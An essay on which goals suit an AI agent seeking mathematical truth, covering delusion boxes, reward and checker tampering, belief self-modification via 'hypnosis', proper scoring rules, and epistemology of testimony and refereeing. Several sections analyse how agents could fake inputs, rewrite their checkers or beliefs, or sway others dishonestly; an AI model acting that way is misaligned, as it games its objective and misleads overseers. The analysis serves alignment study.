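The same mistake is possible with a proof goal. If the agent gets its utility when a green light reports that a checker has accepted a proof, the box can show a green light. The designer can avoid this by having the utility function itself check, line by line, whatever string the agent observes and award 1 only if the string is a valid proof of φ in the stated system.

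The box can't fake a valid proof the way a forger can fake a banknote, because any string that passes a correct check is a proof. The box displays only what the agent's program outputs, so the agent must either have a proof already or write a program that finds one. A program could display one string after another until the utility function accepted something, but this is the same hopeless search that faced the owner of the disk of all strings. If φ has no proof in the system, no display will work. Ring and Orseau's agents have unlimited computing power, so they could find a proof by computation alone and then have the box display it. They would be using the box without being deluded about anything.

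A proof consists of symbols, and a copy is as good as the original, so an agent that wants a proof can tell from the symbols alone that it has succeeded. Most goals don't have this advantage. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, can't tell from a picture of a diamond that it has one.

This protection covers only what goes into the utility function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the inputs of a reward function from tampering with the function itself. An agent with a proof goal might rewrite its checker to accept everything, and a checker with a bug would accept some non-proofs even if nobody tampered with it. A standard solution to the rewriting problem is to have the agent judge every plan by its current utility function. Such an agent would foresee that the rewritten checker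 would accept non-proofs, and would give that future a score of 0.

It is less obvious how the delusion box could help an agent with a belief goal. The agent could have the box display a thousand messages from eminent mathematicians vouching for φ. But the agent knows that it wrote the program, so the messages are no evidence for φ and its credence should stay at 0.6. The box can work for a reward-seeker without producing false beliefs, because the reward-seeker doesn't care if it knows that its reward signal is fake. An agent with a belief goal has to go further and forget that it programmed the box, spoil its own reasoning, or overwrite its credence with a new number.

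### Scoring the model instead of the screen

The box tempts agents that judge their success by what reaches their sensors. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed that an agent should instead judge by its model of the world. The agent infers this model from its whole history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from the model's state. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about how they are.

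He works through a small example. The environment has three switches, s, r and v, and the agent can see s and v but not r. At each step it guesses the position of r and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. The switches change as follows:

- r takes the position that s had one step earlier.
- v takes the position that r had one step earlier.
- s comes on if exactly one of r and v was on a step earlier, and otherwise goes off. With a probability of 1%, it does the opposite.

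The agent can also replace its observations with anything it likes, but Hibbard proves that it won't once it has learned how the switches work. As long as it keeps watching s, it always knows where r will be next. If it replaces its observations, it has to extrapolate from the last real one, and each 1% chance of an unexpected change makes its guesses a little worse, until they are hardly better than a coin toss.

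This doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents calculate utility from observations alone. Hibbard's agent also takes its own actions into account, so it can tell when it has fabricated its observations. Hibbard gives two examples and admits that he has no general proof. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match anything in the model. If the environment is fully predictable, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything.

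Mathematics is predictable in this way, since φ never changes. For a truth goal, Hibbard's formula gives the credence in φ that the agent's history supports, so the truth goal again looks like the belief goal. But Hibbard's agent uses the credence that follows from its model and everything that has happened, including the fact that it programmed the box or visited a hypnotist, whereas an agent with a belief goal uses whatever credence it will actually have.

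### When the belief is the goal

Everitt and colleagues developed Hibbard's idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. They worry, for example, that a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and so stop driving. Their remedy is to base the reward on the agent's "belief state" instead of the raw signal. The belief state is a predictive model's summary of what the agent has seen and done. A car that knew about the bug would believe that it was still on the motorway, and it would get no reward for being there.

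The obvious next move for the car is to tamper with its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues consider two ways of designing an agent that might be able to do this. One kind of agent plans on the understanding that if its model changes, its later actions will follow the new model. The other kind ignores this and plans as if its present model will choose all its later actions. In both cases, the agent uses its *present* model to work out the belief states that it is trying to bring about. They reach two conclusions:

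- An agent that takes the change into account may have a reason to *preserve* its predictive model (their claim 8).
- An agent that ignores the change has no reason to influence its predictive model at all (claim 9).

The agent has reason to preserve its model because a new one might encode beliefs differently. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of the first of two possible states. One model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models but kept the same reward function, the function would match each probability to the wrong state, and the agent would start working towards the opposite of what it had wanted.

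Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the model and react to it, the agent might want to change it to influence their reactions. Even when the assumptions hold, the remedy works only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the agent has done its task, and the observations sometimes reveal this. These conditions are demanding, but a careful designer could hope to meet them for a car.

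The remedy of protecting the model doesn't carry over to the belief goal. The car's designer cares about where the car is and uses the car's belief as the best available evidence of its location, so protecting the model keeps that evidence reliable. An agent that wants to believe φ isn't using its belief as evidence of anything, so it has no reason to keep the belief reliable.

Judging plans by one's present utility function doesn't help either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and evaluates them with its current utility function. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it change its utility function to "return 1". If it evaluates that future with its current utility function, it sees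 that it would stop winning games, so it leaves the bug alone. But an agent with a belief goal can foresee everything that hypnosis will do to it and still give the result the highest score under its current utility function. The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that utility doesn't depend on the agent's changes to itself, and with a belief goal it does.

A designer could still require the agent to count only the credence that its present model would reach from the full record of what it has done and seen. This would stop the tampering, but the agent would no longer have a belief goal. By the averaging argument, every act, including the hypnosis, would then have an expected utility of p, just as it does for an agent that wants φ to be true.

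## Does aiming at true belief or knowledge prevent tampering?

Changing the belief goal to require a true belief doesn't prevent tampering, because the agent can't affect whether φ is true but can still affect whether it believes φ. Asking for an accurate credence works better, at least while φ is the only statement that counts.

### "Believe φ, and φ is true"

Suppose the agent's utility is c × t, where c is its credence in φ and t is 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. Its credence is 0.7, and the hypnotist again offers to raise it to 1.

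- If the agent leaves its credence alone, it has a 0.7 chance of getting 0.7, so its expected utility is 0.49.
- If it accepts, it has a 0.7 chance of getting 1, so its expected utility is 0.70.

This agent still expects to gain from tampering, but the gain is 0.21 rather than the 0.3 that an agent with a plain belief goal would expect. The gain shrinks almost to nothing if φ is almost certainly false, but it never becomes a loss, because the agent gets 0 when φ is false, whatever it believes.

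William James saw that wanting to believe truths isn't enough. As Berker (2013) explains in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, someone with only that aim could achieve it by believing everything, so we need a second aim of avoiding falsehoods. Suppose, then, that an agent with credence c in φ gets utility c if φ is true and 1 − c if φ is false. The philosopher Alvin Goldman used a similar measure to compare social practices such as legal systems. The agent's utility function treats φ and its negation alike, but it still gives the agent a reason to exaggerate its confidence. If its credence is 0.7, leaving it alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while editing it to 1 has an expected utility of 0.70. If its credence were below 0.5, the agent would have itself hypnotised into certainty that φ is *false*.

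### Scores that reward an honest credence

The trouble with Goldman's measure is that it rises in a straight line, so the best credence is always at one end. A curved measure can avoid this. Let the agent's utility be

1 − (c − t)².

Small errors now reduce utility slightly, and large ones reduce it a lot. If the agent leaves its credence at 0.7, it gets 0.91 if φ is true and 0.51 if φ is false, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it tampers by setting its credence to 1, it gets 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false, for a lower expected utility of 0.70.

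The same holds for any starting credence. If the agent's present credence is p and it considers changing it to x, its expected utility is

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest when x = p, so squared error is a proper scoring rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* calls a rule proper if a credence's expected score, calculated from some probability, is highest when the credence equals that probability. The best-known proper rule, the Brier score, is based on squared error.

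The squared error can be understood as money lost on bets. Suppose someone will offer the agent a ticket that pays 1 if φ is true, at a price picked at random between 0 and 1, and the agent buys if the price is below its credence c. If φ is true, the agent misses the profit at every price above c, which costs it (1 − c)² / 2 on average. If φ is false, it loses what it paid at every price below c, which costs it c² / 2 on average. Both are half the squared error. Different assumptions about which decisions the agent will face give different scores, but Levinstein shows that, under some natural assumptions, the expected loss from acting on a credence is always a proper scoring rule.

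The table compares the four goals for an agent with a credence of 0.7. The last column is for an inquiry that is certain to settle φ.

| Utility | Leave credence at 0.7 | Edit it to 1 | Settle φ honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in φ | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Credence × truth | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Credence in whichever of φ and not-φ is true | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy (squared error) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

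An agent that wants true belief in φ is indifferent between hypnosis and a conclusive inquiry, so it will choose whichever takes less effort, and that will nearly always be hypnosis.

The protection holds only as judged by the agent's current beliefs. An agent that is already certain of φ because of a mistake will expect a perfect score and see no reason to check.

Unlike the belief goal, the accuracy goal doesn't favour φ. The agent can still prefer that φ be true without gaining a reason to tamper, since a bonus of 0.2 × t for φ's being true adds 0.14 to the expected value of every option and doesn't change which is best. But a bonus of 0.2 × c for *believing* φ moves the agent's best credence from 0.7 to 0.8. Any bonus for believing φ, however small, gives an uncertain agent a reason to tamper a little.

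Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that propriety can't be a true requirement on measures of accuracy within epistemic decision theory, the project of judging credences by their expected value. A designer can still choose a proper score for one agent without believing that every reasonable way of valuing accuracy is proper.

### Why it now pays to inquire

The previous section's search for counterexamples was worth nothing to an agent with a belief goal and a credence of 0.6. With the accuracy goal, the same agent expects a score of 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 if it doesn't search. If it searches, it has a 0.2 chance of finding a counterexample and scoring 1. It has a 0.8 chance of finding none, which raises its credence to 0.75 and its expected score to about 0.81. Its expected score from searching is therefore 0.85, so the search is worth 0.09.

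I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind in 1967. If an agent can make a decision now or run a free experiment first, the experiment never lowers its expected utility. This is because the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the experiment, and it will do something else only if the result makes that look better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

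Good's theorem is about practical decisions, but one can also treat choosing a credence as a decision. Graham Oddie showed in 1997 that if accuracy is measured by a proper score and the agent updates on evidence in the standard way, free information never lowers the agent's expected accuracy. Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, reaches a similar result from weaker assumptions.

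Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking changes only the agent's beliefs. A poker player may be worse off for a free look at her opponent's cards if the opponent sees her looking and folds. This problem matters less for φ than for most subjects, because looking can't change whether φ is true.

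### What knowledge adds

Knowledge requires more than true belief. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe φ, gets heads, and becomes certain of φ, which happens to be true. Her belief is perfectly accurate, but she doesn't know φ, because she based the belief on a coin toss. Roughly, knowledge also requires that the belief be formed in a way suited to producing true beliefs.

It is surprisingly hard to say why the origin of a true belief should matter. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get you there as well as one who knows the way. He answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend would run away unless tied down. True opinions do as much good as knowledge while they stay, but they tend to leave until one "makes them fast with causal reasoning" (Perseids translation,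 1924).

Kempe's readers illustrate Socrates' point. They had good reason to believe the four-colour theorem, and it was true, but they didn't know it, because their reason was a flawed argument. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who used examples like this in 1963 to argue that justified true belief isn't always knowledge. When Heawood found the flaw, Kempe's readers lost their reason to believe the theorem.

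Some philosophers find Socrates' answer incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses the "swamping problem", which is that a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable method, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. This may be right about a belief someone already has, but the method can matter a great deal to an agent who is still choosing how to *get* a belief and doesn't yet know whether it will be true.

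Suppose an agent gets 1 if it knows φ and 0 otherwise. Its credence of 0.7 doesn't amount to knowledge, so doing nothing scores 0. Hypnosis also scores 0, even if φ is true. If a search has a 50% chance of finding a proof when φ is true, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Unlike the agent that wanted true belief, this one gains nothing from hypnosis. It still favours φ, since a refutation scores 0.

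### Who decides whether the agent knows?

The hypnotist could improve his offer to make the agent certain of φ by also giving it a false memory of having checked a proof. The agent would then believe that it knew φ.

If the agent judges this plan beforehand, with its present utility function, it sees that the memory would be false and scores the plan 0. But if the designer took a shortcut and made the agent's utility depend on whether it *believes* that it knows φ, the plan scores 1. That utility function is a belief goal about a different statement, "I know φ". Having an outside examiner judge instead would help only if the agent couldn't fool the examiner, who could also make honest mistakes.

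Even an honest agent can't always tell whether it has met the condition. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, compares the condition to a speed limit. A driver who misreads a sign because of an optical illusion may have an excellent excuse for going 55 where the limit is 45, but she should still slow down. Similarly, Kempe's readers should have kept investigating, even though they were justified in thinking they were done.

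Whitcomb argues that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. It would be odd to say "I know that φ is true, but I'm curious whether it is", much as it would be odd to stay hungry after a proper meal. He also appeals to lotteries. If you have one ticket among millions, you can justifiably believe that it will lose, and it probably will, but he thinks you still shouldn't treat the question as closed, because you don't know. Mathematics has similar cases. In one standard test for primes, a number that isn't prime has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is below one in a trillion. Once a number has passed twenty rounds, an agent with an accuracy goal would gain almost nothing from a proof that it is prime. If Whitcomb's view of lotteries carries over, an agent that wants knowledge could still get what it wants from the proof, because the test alone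 doesn't give it knowledge.

Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds a rival view, points out that small children and animals are curious without having any concept of knowledge. He also holds that, seen from outside, their curiosity ends when they become convinced of something, whether or not they know it. Whitcomb replies to the first point that Aristotle could be thirsty for H₂O without having the concept of H₂O. He answers the second with the example of a pill that makes you feel nourished, which would stop you feeling hungry without giving you what hunger is a desire for.

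I think Whitcomb is right, for the same reason Wittgenstein was right about the apple. Kvanvig identifies what curiosity is for by what makes it stop, which is the mistake Russell made about desire. Kvanvig may well be right about what makes people stop being curious, and a designer who copied that feature of human curiosity would get an agent whose curiosity could be satisfied by hypnosis.

### Giving up one truth for many

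Aiming at accuracy prevents the agent from tampering with its credence in φ only if φ is the only statement that counts. Suppose a foundation gives grants only to people who are certain of φ, and can always spot a pretender. A grant would let the agent settle ten other conjectures, each of which it now thinks is 50% likely. By its current credences, moving its credence in φ from 0.7 to 1 would lower its expected accuracy about φ by 0.09. Settling one conjecture would raise its expected accuracy about that conjecture from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25, so tampering would be worthwhile even if the grant let the agent settle only one.

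Berker uses an older case like this one, from Roderick Firth by way of Richard Fumerton. An atheist scientist can get a grant only by coming to believe in God, and the grant would lead to many true beliefs about other things. Almost everyone agrees that the belief in God would be unjustified. Critics of utilitarianism say that it ignores the separateness of persons when it allows sacrificing one person for the good of five. Berker argues that theories which justify beliefs by their contribution to true belief similarly ignore the separateness of *propositions*. He thinks it is never acceptable to believe one thing for the sake of being right about others, even though it may sometimes be acceptable to sacrifice one person for others.

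Hilary Greaves gave a purer example in 2013, one that doesn't involve money. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain of what she sees, x is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her best expected score is 1 + 10 × 0.75 = 8.5. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can predict this perfectly and score 0 + 10 = 10.

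The truth of an ordinary mathematical statement doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so Emily's situation can't arise for such statements. A case like the foundation's offer still can, because an agent's beliefs may affect which theorems it gets the chance to learn.

One reply is to count only the accuracy of a belief itself, not its effects. Berker finds this unmotivated, because if true beliefs are what matter, it shouldn't matter whether one gets them directly or through a grant. Another reply is to count only present accuracy. That removes the appeal of the grant, but Berker objects that deliberation takes time, and someone who starts thinking about a hard question wants to be right when they finish. An agent that cared only about its present accuracy would turn down the hypnotist, but it would also never look for a proof.

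Berker adds that neither reply removes every trade-off. Suppose three claims each seem compelling, and you learn that exactly one of them is false. If you go back to believing all three, you have two true beliefs and one false one at the same moment, and the gain doesn't come through the beliefs' effects. You come out ahead on a simple count of truths against falsehoods, but surely you ought to suspend judgement. The example has less force against a proper score, because if you think each claim is two-thirds likely, a credence of 2/3 in each has a higher expected score than certainty in all three.

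Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply to Greaves by separating beliefs from acts. In an example they borrow from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Acts, like the shopping, are good if they make the world fit what we want, while beliefs, like the record, are good if they fit the world, however it came to be that way. If Emily denied that there was a child in front of her, she would be in an irrational state, since she could see that more accurate credences were available.

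This seems a good answer to what Emily should believe. But Konek and Levinstein accept that if she wants only accuracy, *taking the bribe* is the act that best achieves it. Visiting a hypnotist is also an act, so while their reply may rescue the theory of rational belief, it gives a designer no reason to expect that an agent built to maximise accuracy will leave its beliefs alone.

### Easy questions

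If every statement counts equally, an agent can also raise its score without learning anything worth knowing. It could work through sums, or memorise Berker's example of a trivial truth, the phone number of the 323rd person in an out-of-date directory for Wichita, Kansas. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, but not their knowledge-seeker, had a similar weakness and used the delusion box to show itself something predictable.

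Averaging makes things worse. An agent with perfect accuracy on ten sums and an expected accuracy of 0.79 on φ has an average of about 0.98, which would rise to 1 if the agent forgot that it had ever heard of φ. The standard theory gives little guidance here because, as Carr points out in *Epistemic Expansions*, it usually compares only belief states with the same conceptual resources.

Goldman's remedy is to count only questions that interest the person asking. The philosopher Isaac Levi valued informative answers as well as true ones, and Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson, in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that scientific progress makes it untenable to treat accuracy as the only epistemic value. Weighting statements by interest would stop the agent from collecting phone numbers, but as Berker notes, it would still allow trade-offs, because the grant could fund answers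 to very interesting questions.

A designer could instead fix the list of statements in advance, so that forgetting one counts as having no idea about it. The shortest such list contains only φ. With that list, the agent can't gain by sacrificing accuracy about φ for accuracy about other statements, but tampering can still raise its expected score in one way. Suppose the foundation asks only for a credence of 0.99, and the grant would pay for a search that is sure to settle φ itself. An agent that wants to be accurate about φ in ten years expects to score 1 if it has its credence raised today and takes the money, and 0.79 if it doesn't and has no other way to find out.

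## Is being told that a theorem is proved enough?

Being told that φ has been proved is enough for an agent that wants to believe φ, and may be enough for one that wants to know φ, but not for one that wants a proof. It makes no difference to an agent that only wants φ to be true, since the truth of φ doesn't depend on what anyone reports.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in φ, and a colleague tells it that somebody has proved φ. The agent thinks the colleague would say this 90% of the time if φ were true and 3% of the time if φ were false. Its credence rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.009), or nearly 0.99. The colleague's report is evidence for φ only because he doesn't say the same about every conjecture. The rise is a gain of 0.29 for a belief goal, and fully satisfies one with a threshold of 0.95. The agent couldn't have *expected* this gain, because the colleague might have said nothing,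 which would have lowered its credence to about 0.19.

### Word of a proof and a copy of one

An agent that wants a proof still doesn't have one after hearing that the theorem is proved, but the news can change what it does. Suppose a proof has a utility of 1, and searching for one reduces utility by 0.4 and succeeds half the time if φ is true. At a credence of 0.7 in φ, the search has an expected value of 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05, so the agent doesn't search. At 0.99, the expected value is 0.095, so it would search, though asking the colleague for a copy of the proof would be more sensible.

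An agent who receives a copy of the proof has a token of it and probably access to it, but may not understand it. Until someone checks the file, though, the agent has only the sender's word that it contains a proof. A zero-knowledge proof falls between being told and receiving a copy, because it gives the listener strong evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's honesty, but no copy.

### Trusting de Branges

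Philosophers disagree about whether someone can know that φ is true only from being told so. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), John Hardwig argued that modern researchers can't personally collect all the evidence they rely on. When A takes B's word for something, A's grounds include B's competence, care and honesty, so B's character matters as well as the evidence. Hardwig thought this was true even of mathematics, and one of his examples is Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture.

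In 1916, Ludwig Bieberbach studied functions of the form f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, where z is a complex number less than 1 in size and f never takes the same value twice. He conjectured that the size of aₙ is never more than n. By the early 1980s, mathematicians had proved this only for n up to 6. De Branges announced a proof for every n in 1984, in a book-length manuscript.

ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) remarks that mathematicians will probably ignore a proof of a famous conjecture posted online unless its author is well known. De Branges was well known, but partly for announcing proofs that had turned out to be wrong. His colleague Walter Gautschi used a computer to test an inequality that the argument needed. Richard Askey then recognised the inequality as one he and George Gasper had already published. Finally, a seminar in Leningrad went through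 the proof with de Branges and confirmed it.

An analyst who used the theorem in 1985 without reading the proof trusted all these people. Either she knew the theorem without having the evidence for it, or hardly anyone outside Leningrad knew it.

One objection to Hardwig is that the analyst could have read the proof instead of relying on this trust. Another is that trust in someone's character may just be a belief about their reliability, which needs evidence like any other belief. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) distinguishes reductionists, who require positive reasons for accepting testimony, from anti-reductionists, who require only that there be no special reason for doubt. Both camps would have advised caution about de Branges before the seminar and acceptance after it. The mathematicians who doubted him had evidence about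 his character, and the seminar settled the matter by checking the proof. The case therefore supports Hardwig's claim that mathematicians depend on one another, but not his stronger claim that character is more basic than evidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, philosophers also dispute whether testimony can generate knowledge or only pass it on. If it can only pass it on, the chain of testimony must start with someone who knows. A student who heard the four-colour theorem from a professor in 1885 believed something true on good authority, but the chain led back to Kempe's flawed argument. A student today may hear the same words and come to know the theorem. So whether testimony satisfies a knowledge goal can depend on facts about its source that the hearer cannot see.

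### Your earlier self as a witness

Even a purist who refuses to rely on anything she hasn't proved herself has to take her own word for parts of a long proof. On page 80 she uses a lemma that she checked last week on page 3, and she can't keep both pages in mind at once. If her notebook reads "Lemma 3: done", that is testimony from her earlier self, who may have been tired. Even if she has a 0.999 probability of being right about each line, her chance of getting 1,000 independent lines right is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. René Descartes advised running through a long deduction repeatedly until one could take in almost all of it at once, which is hard to do with 80 pages.

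Roderick Chisholm concluded that someone who relies on memory in a proof doesn't know the result a priori, meaning independently of experience. Tyler Burge disagreed in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that remembering an earlier line just keeps it available and doesn't add a premise such as "my memory is reliable" to the proof. Malmgren quotes Burge's term for such a process in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* The term is "purely preservative", which means that the process adds neither subject matter nor support.

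Burge then made the same claim about listening. Hearing a speaker makes her thought available to you, just as memory makes your own earlier thought available. He held that you are entitled to accept what you understand someone to be presenting as true, unless you have stronger reasons not to. *Cognition through Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Burge distinguishes this entitlement from justification, which requires being able to cite reasons. If the speaker knows φ a priori because she has proved it, you can then know φ a priori from her word.

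In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge extended the argument to machines, disagreeing with philosophers who thought that Appel and Haken's use of a computer had made the four-colour theorem empirical knowledge, like the result of an experiment. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with Burge, on the grounds that the program only automated forms of reasoning that people already used.

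Malmgren rejects the analogy between listening and memory, and there does seem to be an important difference. If someone asks why you believe φ, you will say "because she told me", and you know that she told you only because you heard her. So your experience of hearing her seems to be part of your reason for believing φ, not just the way the thought reached you. The mathematician on page 80 isn't offering "I remember it" as a reason for Lemma 3, since her reason is the argument on page 3. A critic could also use the analogy to argue that long proofs have always depended on experience, because relying on memory is like relying on a witness.

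Most agents needn't care about the first objection, even though it seems strong. If someone learns the four-colour theorem from a good textbook, both sides can agree that she knows it. They disagree only about whether her knowledge is a priori, which matters to an agent only if its goal requires a priori knowledge.

### Whose random numbers?

Mathematicians rely on testimony all the time, yet their journals publish proofs rather than reports that somebody has one. Easwaran's *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2008) explains this with a property he calls transferability. An argument is transferable if a suitable expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps. She doesn't need to know who wrote them or how the author found them, so a valid proof can convince her even if it comes from a habitual liar.

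Some very strong evidence isn't transferable, such as evidence from the Miller–Rabin test, the test for primes in the previous section. The test is especially simple when the number n being tested leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 4. In that case, choose a number a below n, raise it to the power (n − 1)/2, and take the remainder on division by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1 or n − 1. Any other remainder shows that n isn't prime, and a is then called a witness.

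When n = 91, which is 7 × 13, the power is 45. Choosing a = 2 gives a remainder of 57, so 2 is a witness. But 18 of the numbers from 1 to 90 are not witnesses, including 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. An author who tests five numbers chosen independently at random has a chance of (18/90)⁵, or 1 in 3,125, of missing every witness. A dishonest author can print 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17, and readers who repeat the five calculations will find them all correct.

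91 is easy to factor, but the same test works for numbers that are too large to factor. Michael Rabin proved that twenty honest trials are almost conclusive. But suppose a reader initially thinks a large number is equally likely to be prime or not, and that if it isn't prime, there is a 1% chance the author rigged the list. After she sees twenty successful trials, her credence that the number is prime is about 1 / (1 + 0.01), or 99%. Two hundred trials would barely raise it, because her remaining doubt is about the author.

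The author could agree to take the trial numbers from a fixed source, such as the digits of π. Easwaran replies that this doesn't always help, because the author may be free to choose n. If a theorem needs only some prime from a large set, the author can search the set for a non-prime that passes the test with those digits.

Fallis (2002) argued in *What Do Mathematicians Want?* that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic primality tests. He compared Rabin's test with trial division, which tries every possible divisor up to √n and counts as a deductive proof that n is prime if none divides it. Trial division takes far more calculations, so there are more opportunities for mistakes.

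Computer errors can make the random test more reliable than trial division. Suppose that n is the product of two large primes, and that a computer makes an independent mistake in one calculation in a billion. Trial division will wrongly declare n prime if the computer makes a mistake when dividing by the smaller prime factor, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Twenty rounds of Rabin's test, with mistakes at the same rate, will wrongly declare n prime less than once in a trillion times. Greater caution therefore can't explain why mathematicians accept trial division as a proof but not Rabin's test.

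Fallis also considered other explanations. Mathematicians value understanding, but trial division doesn't provide much of it either. They might want to be able to find mistakes later, but that isn't always possible with proofs. In one case, two groups of topologists claimed contradictory results, and careful study turned up no error in either proof. If someone doubts a Rabin test, they can test more numbers.

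Jackson (2009) also uses this last point to reply to Easwaran, in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*. An author can write that 2⁶⁹⁷²⁵⁹³ − 1 is prime and invite readers to run the test with their own random numbers. The author's own list of random numbers is then a historical detail that readers needn't trust. Easwaran had objected that a reader who does this produces a different argument from the author's. Jackson answers that ordinary proofs also leave readers to fill in steps in their own way. For example, one reader may check that 3/10 < 4/13 by cross-multiplying, and another by comparing decimals.

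Jackson seems right that the reader can avoid relying on the author. But the author passes on a recipe for producing evidence, which each reader has to follow again, whereas a written proof is the evidence. Easwaran thinks this matters to a community more than to an individual. If all the arguments are public, later mathematicians with stricter standards can go back and find old mistakes. Fallis replied in 2011 that mathematicians do have collective goals of this kind, but that transferability doesn't explain why they reject probabilistic proofs *completely*.

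An agent with a belief goal or an accuracy goal can take Jackson's advice and run the test for itself. The dispute makes no difference to an agent with a proof goal, because no number of successful trials is a proof in a formal system.

### How much do referees check?

Transferability lets readers check a proof, but they often leave this to a referee, an expert whom a journal asks to assess a paper. In March 2009, Geist and colleagues asked 27 editors of mathematical journals about refereeing, choosing nine each from what they judged to be top, middle and lower journals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 13 editors who replied gave judging novelty an average importance of 4.7 and checking correctness 4.5.

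Of the eleven editors who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six said all proofs in detail and five said some. One of the six added that in practice they were happy to find a referee who checked some. On average, the editors thought about 52% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. One said almost nothing needed checking if, for example, the author was well known. Thirteen replies can't establish much about mathematics as a whole, but they make it hard to claim that publication guarantees line-by-line checking.

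Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agreed, using a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Mathematical journals usually ask only one referee, so the researchers used conferences, where each paper has several. One mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. This suggests that mathematical referees share standards, but they could agree and still miss an error, as Kempe's readers did.

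The sociologist Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 journal editors and studied more than 100 referee reports, and likewise found that peer review adds only a little certainty. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) used interviews with mathematicians about their refereeing to study the gaps that authors leave on purpose, and found that refereeing does limit some kinds of gap.

Many mathematicians therefore want more than one expert's word before they build on a theorem whose proof they haven't checked. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) argues that this is reasonable because experts check in different ways, depending on their background and preferences. Suppose a proof has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and each expert has a 50% chance of spotting an error if there is one. One favourable report lowers the chance of an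 error to 5.3%. If the experts check independently, three favourable reports lower it to 1.4% and five to about 0.3%. But if they all check the same steps in the same way, it stays at 5.3% however many report. So an agent that relies on testimony should consider how differently the experts checked the proof as well as how many checked it.

### A prize for being accepted

Some goals depend on what other people believe. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each for solutions to several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its current rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), it won't consider a solution until a suitable outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The institute alone decides whether they do.

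An agent that wanted the prize would have a different goal from any discussed so far. A valid proof isn't enough to win it, and the agent's own confidence doesn't count. If Kempe's journal had qualified, he could have met these three conditions by 1881 with a flawed proof, whereas Heegner couldn't have met them in the 1950s with an essentially correct one. The two-year wait gives critics time to find mistakes, but they took eleven years to find Kempe's. The agent would have no reason to tamper with its own beliefs, but it would have a reason to influence everyone else's, honestly or dishonestly.

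### Is a Lean certificate an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, wrote *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) in response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers that October, many with files for the proof checker Lean. Friedman believes claims that have passed Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

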